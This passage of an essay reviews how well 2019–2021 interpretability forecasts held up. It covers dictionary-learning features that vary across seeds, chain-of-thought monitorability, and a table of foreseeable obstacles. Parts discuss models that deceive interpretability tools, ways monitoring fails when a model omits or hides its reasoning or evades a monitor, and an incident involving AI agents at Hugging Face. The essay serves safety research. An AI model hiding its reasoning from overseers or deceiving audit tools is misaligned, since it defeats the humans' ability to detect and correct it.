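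If two dictionaries have *m* entries each and share a fraction *s*, together they contain this many distinct features:

$$m(2-s)$$

For Llama, the two dictionaries together contain about 223,000 distinct features, 70% more than either alone. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses many interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that scale would lead to a single correct list of features.

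The splitting of features into finer ones supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed that smaller dictionaries lack features that larger ones have. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions in another autoencoder's larger dictionary, and found that many of those features were combinations of simpler ones.

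The newest results make the variation look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds contribute most to reconstructing activity and predicting text. Individually, the unstable features matter little and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns, but they partly reflect a recurring structure that each seed divides differently. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary can perform well without having reproducible features.

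The literature that the circuits essay recommended already contained a warning about random seeds. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proved that unsupervised disentanglement methods cannot succeed without built-in assumptions about the data. In its experiments, random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

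The closest precedent was much more reassuring. Arora and colleagues had rerun their sparse coding from different random starts. Two merged dictionaries, with duplicates removed, were about the same size as one, so *s* must have been close to 1. The paper also contained a hint of splitting, since its 2,000 dictionary entries were too coarse to distinguish all the senses of English words. A forecaster who had read both papers could have listed seeds as a risk, but would probably have thought it a small one.

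### Reasoning that people can read

The main forecasts also left out a development that helped researchers. Many leading models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read it without tools for inspecting neurons. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on text the agents had written.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its co-authors include Shah and Hubinger, two of the people whose expectations of interpretability date from 2019.

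In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of a dataset of "visible thoughts", and another $1 million for producing it at scale. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce such thoughts would make them more understandable, and perhaps more capable. The project closed in May 2024. Developers later trained models to reason in text mainly because it made them more capable, which the announcement had not presented as the goal.

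A model's chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or catch bad behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. For example, a model might leave out half of its reasons and still mention the one that matters to an overseer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that faithfulness also depends on how the model receives hints about what someone prefers.

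*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may leave out the information, the text may present it in a form readers can't follow, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. The first is the most serious, because a better monitor can't recover what the model never wrote down. It is also becoming more likely as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Training models to be monitorable helped and also made their reasoning more faithful, but nobody knows how well these gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

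*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already concluded that the method needed significant advances before developers could base a strong safety argument on it. Among other things, developers would have to show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. They would also need future models to keep reasoning in text, but models may stop doing so. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 *Fortune* story about safety experts' alarm at reports of a more efficient design in OpenAI's Astra model, which they feared would make models harder to control.

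Readable reasoning was therefore a stroke of luck that the forecasters could not have counted on, and it may be temporary.

### The obstacles sorted

The speed of AI progress is the hardest obstacle to classify. *Transparency and AGI safety* argued that advanced AI could take much longer than forecasts based on computing power implied, because researchers might need an unknown number of new ideas. Shah replied that many measures of performance were rising predictably and he knew of no compelling reason for them to stop. Shah's expectation has been more accurate, but it was not a forecast of how capable models would be in 2026.

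The table places each obstacle in the first category that fits, starting with obstacles the forecasters stated themselves. The last column gives the earliest clear statement of the obstacle among the works discussed, even if it came from someone other than the forecasters.

| Obstacle | Who could have known | Earliest clear statement |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with several unrelated meanings | The forecasters stated it | February 2016, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* |
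| The cost of understanding a whole large network | The forecasters stated it | October 2019, Wei Dai |
| Models that deceive the tools | The forecasters stated it | November 2019, Hubinger's post on Olah's views |
| No agreed way to measure success | The forecasters stated it | March 2020, Olah and colleagues |
| Convincing explanations without strong tests | Others stated it | October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos |
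| Tools for vision that have no equivalent for text | Others stated it | January 2021, *Transparency and AGI safety* |
| Top examples that mislead about language neurons | Others stated it | April 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues |
| Features that vary between runs | Knowable but not discussed | November 2018, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, about a related method |
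| Features that split in larger dictionaries | Knowable but not discussed | A hint only, in Arora and colleagues |
| The actual speed of AI progress | Not reasonably knowable | None |

The forecasters themselves identified four of the ten obstacles, including the ones that most limited audits and the study of whole networks. However, they did not lower their expectations enough to account for these obstacles.

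The warnings from October 2020 onwards came too late to inform the 2019 forecasts and the circuits essay, but early enough to inform Olah's interview and Hubinger's auditing proposal in 2021.

### The charge of hindsight

People who search old papers for warnings tend to look only for the ones that came true. A fairer test of which obstacles could have been foreseen also includes warnings that turned out to be exaggerated.

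*Transparency and AGI safety* raised the concern that labeling every neuron in a large model with examples would be too expensive. Two years later, researchers used GPT-4 to write a description for every neuron in GPT-2. Many of the descriptions were poor, but cost did not stop the researchers. A forecaster who took the 2018 proof to mean that features could not be separated would have wrongly dismissed dictionary learning, which went on to work better than any earlier method. The proof allows for dictionary learning because the method assumes that only a few features are active at a time, which is the kind of built-in assumption the proof requires.

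Naming an obstacle is also much easier than estimating its size. It was common knowledge in 2020 that some neurons have several meanings, but this would be true whether 5% or 95% of a network's neurons were mixed, and these cases call for very different plans. Paulo and Belrose make a similar point about variation between random seeds. They attribute it to the many solutions that training can settle on, but say that one might have expected those solutions to overlap more. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90%, with smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder.

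It is therefore fair to object that the size of most obstacles is clear only in hindsight, but the objection is weaker where a small experiment could have measured it in advance. In 2021, researchers could have trained two dictionaries on BERT from different seeds and compared them, since Yun's team had already published the training method and Arora's team the way to compare the results. Paulo and Belrose later ran this kind of test on Pythia-160M, a model not much larger than BERT, and found that only 42% of the features were shared. The figure for BERT might have been different, but anything near 42% would have been a reason not to expect a complete and unique list of features.

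### What a careful forecaster could have written in 2021

A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. The table shows what such a person might have written in December 2021 about the following five years. The probabilities are illustrative and come from someone who knows the outcomes, so they don't prove that anyone would have done this well. They are meant to show what the evidence of the time could support.

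| By the end of 2026 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers explain a circuit in a language model and test the explanation by changing the model | 90% | Yes |
| Dictionaries give clearer units than neurons in a commercial language model | 60% | Yes |
| Two large dictionaries that differ only in their seed share most of their features | 75% | No, in the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested |
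| Investigators of a serious AI incident rely mainly on text the AI wrote | 20% | Yes |
| Researchers can list every feature of a leading model | 3% | No |
| A clean audit is enough to rule out a deceptive goal | 3% | No |

The circuits already found in vision models justify the high probability given to finding one in a language model. The 60% for dictionaries is based on the BERT results, lowered to account for the difference in size and the weakness of top examples as evidence. The forecaster would have been most wrong about the investigators' reliance on text, which the main forecasts of the time had left out, and about seeds, because the most relevant evidence on them was reassuring.

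Assigning the two lowest probabilities required no special insight. A complete list of features depended on solving three problems within five years, namely neurons that respond to several unrelated features, scale, and the lack of a measure of success. Olah's team had described at least two of these as serious. Ruling out deception was even harder, as Hubinger had acknowledged in 2019 and 2021.
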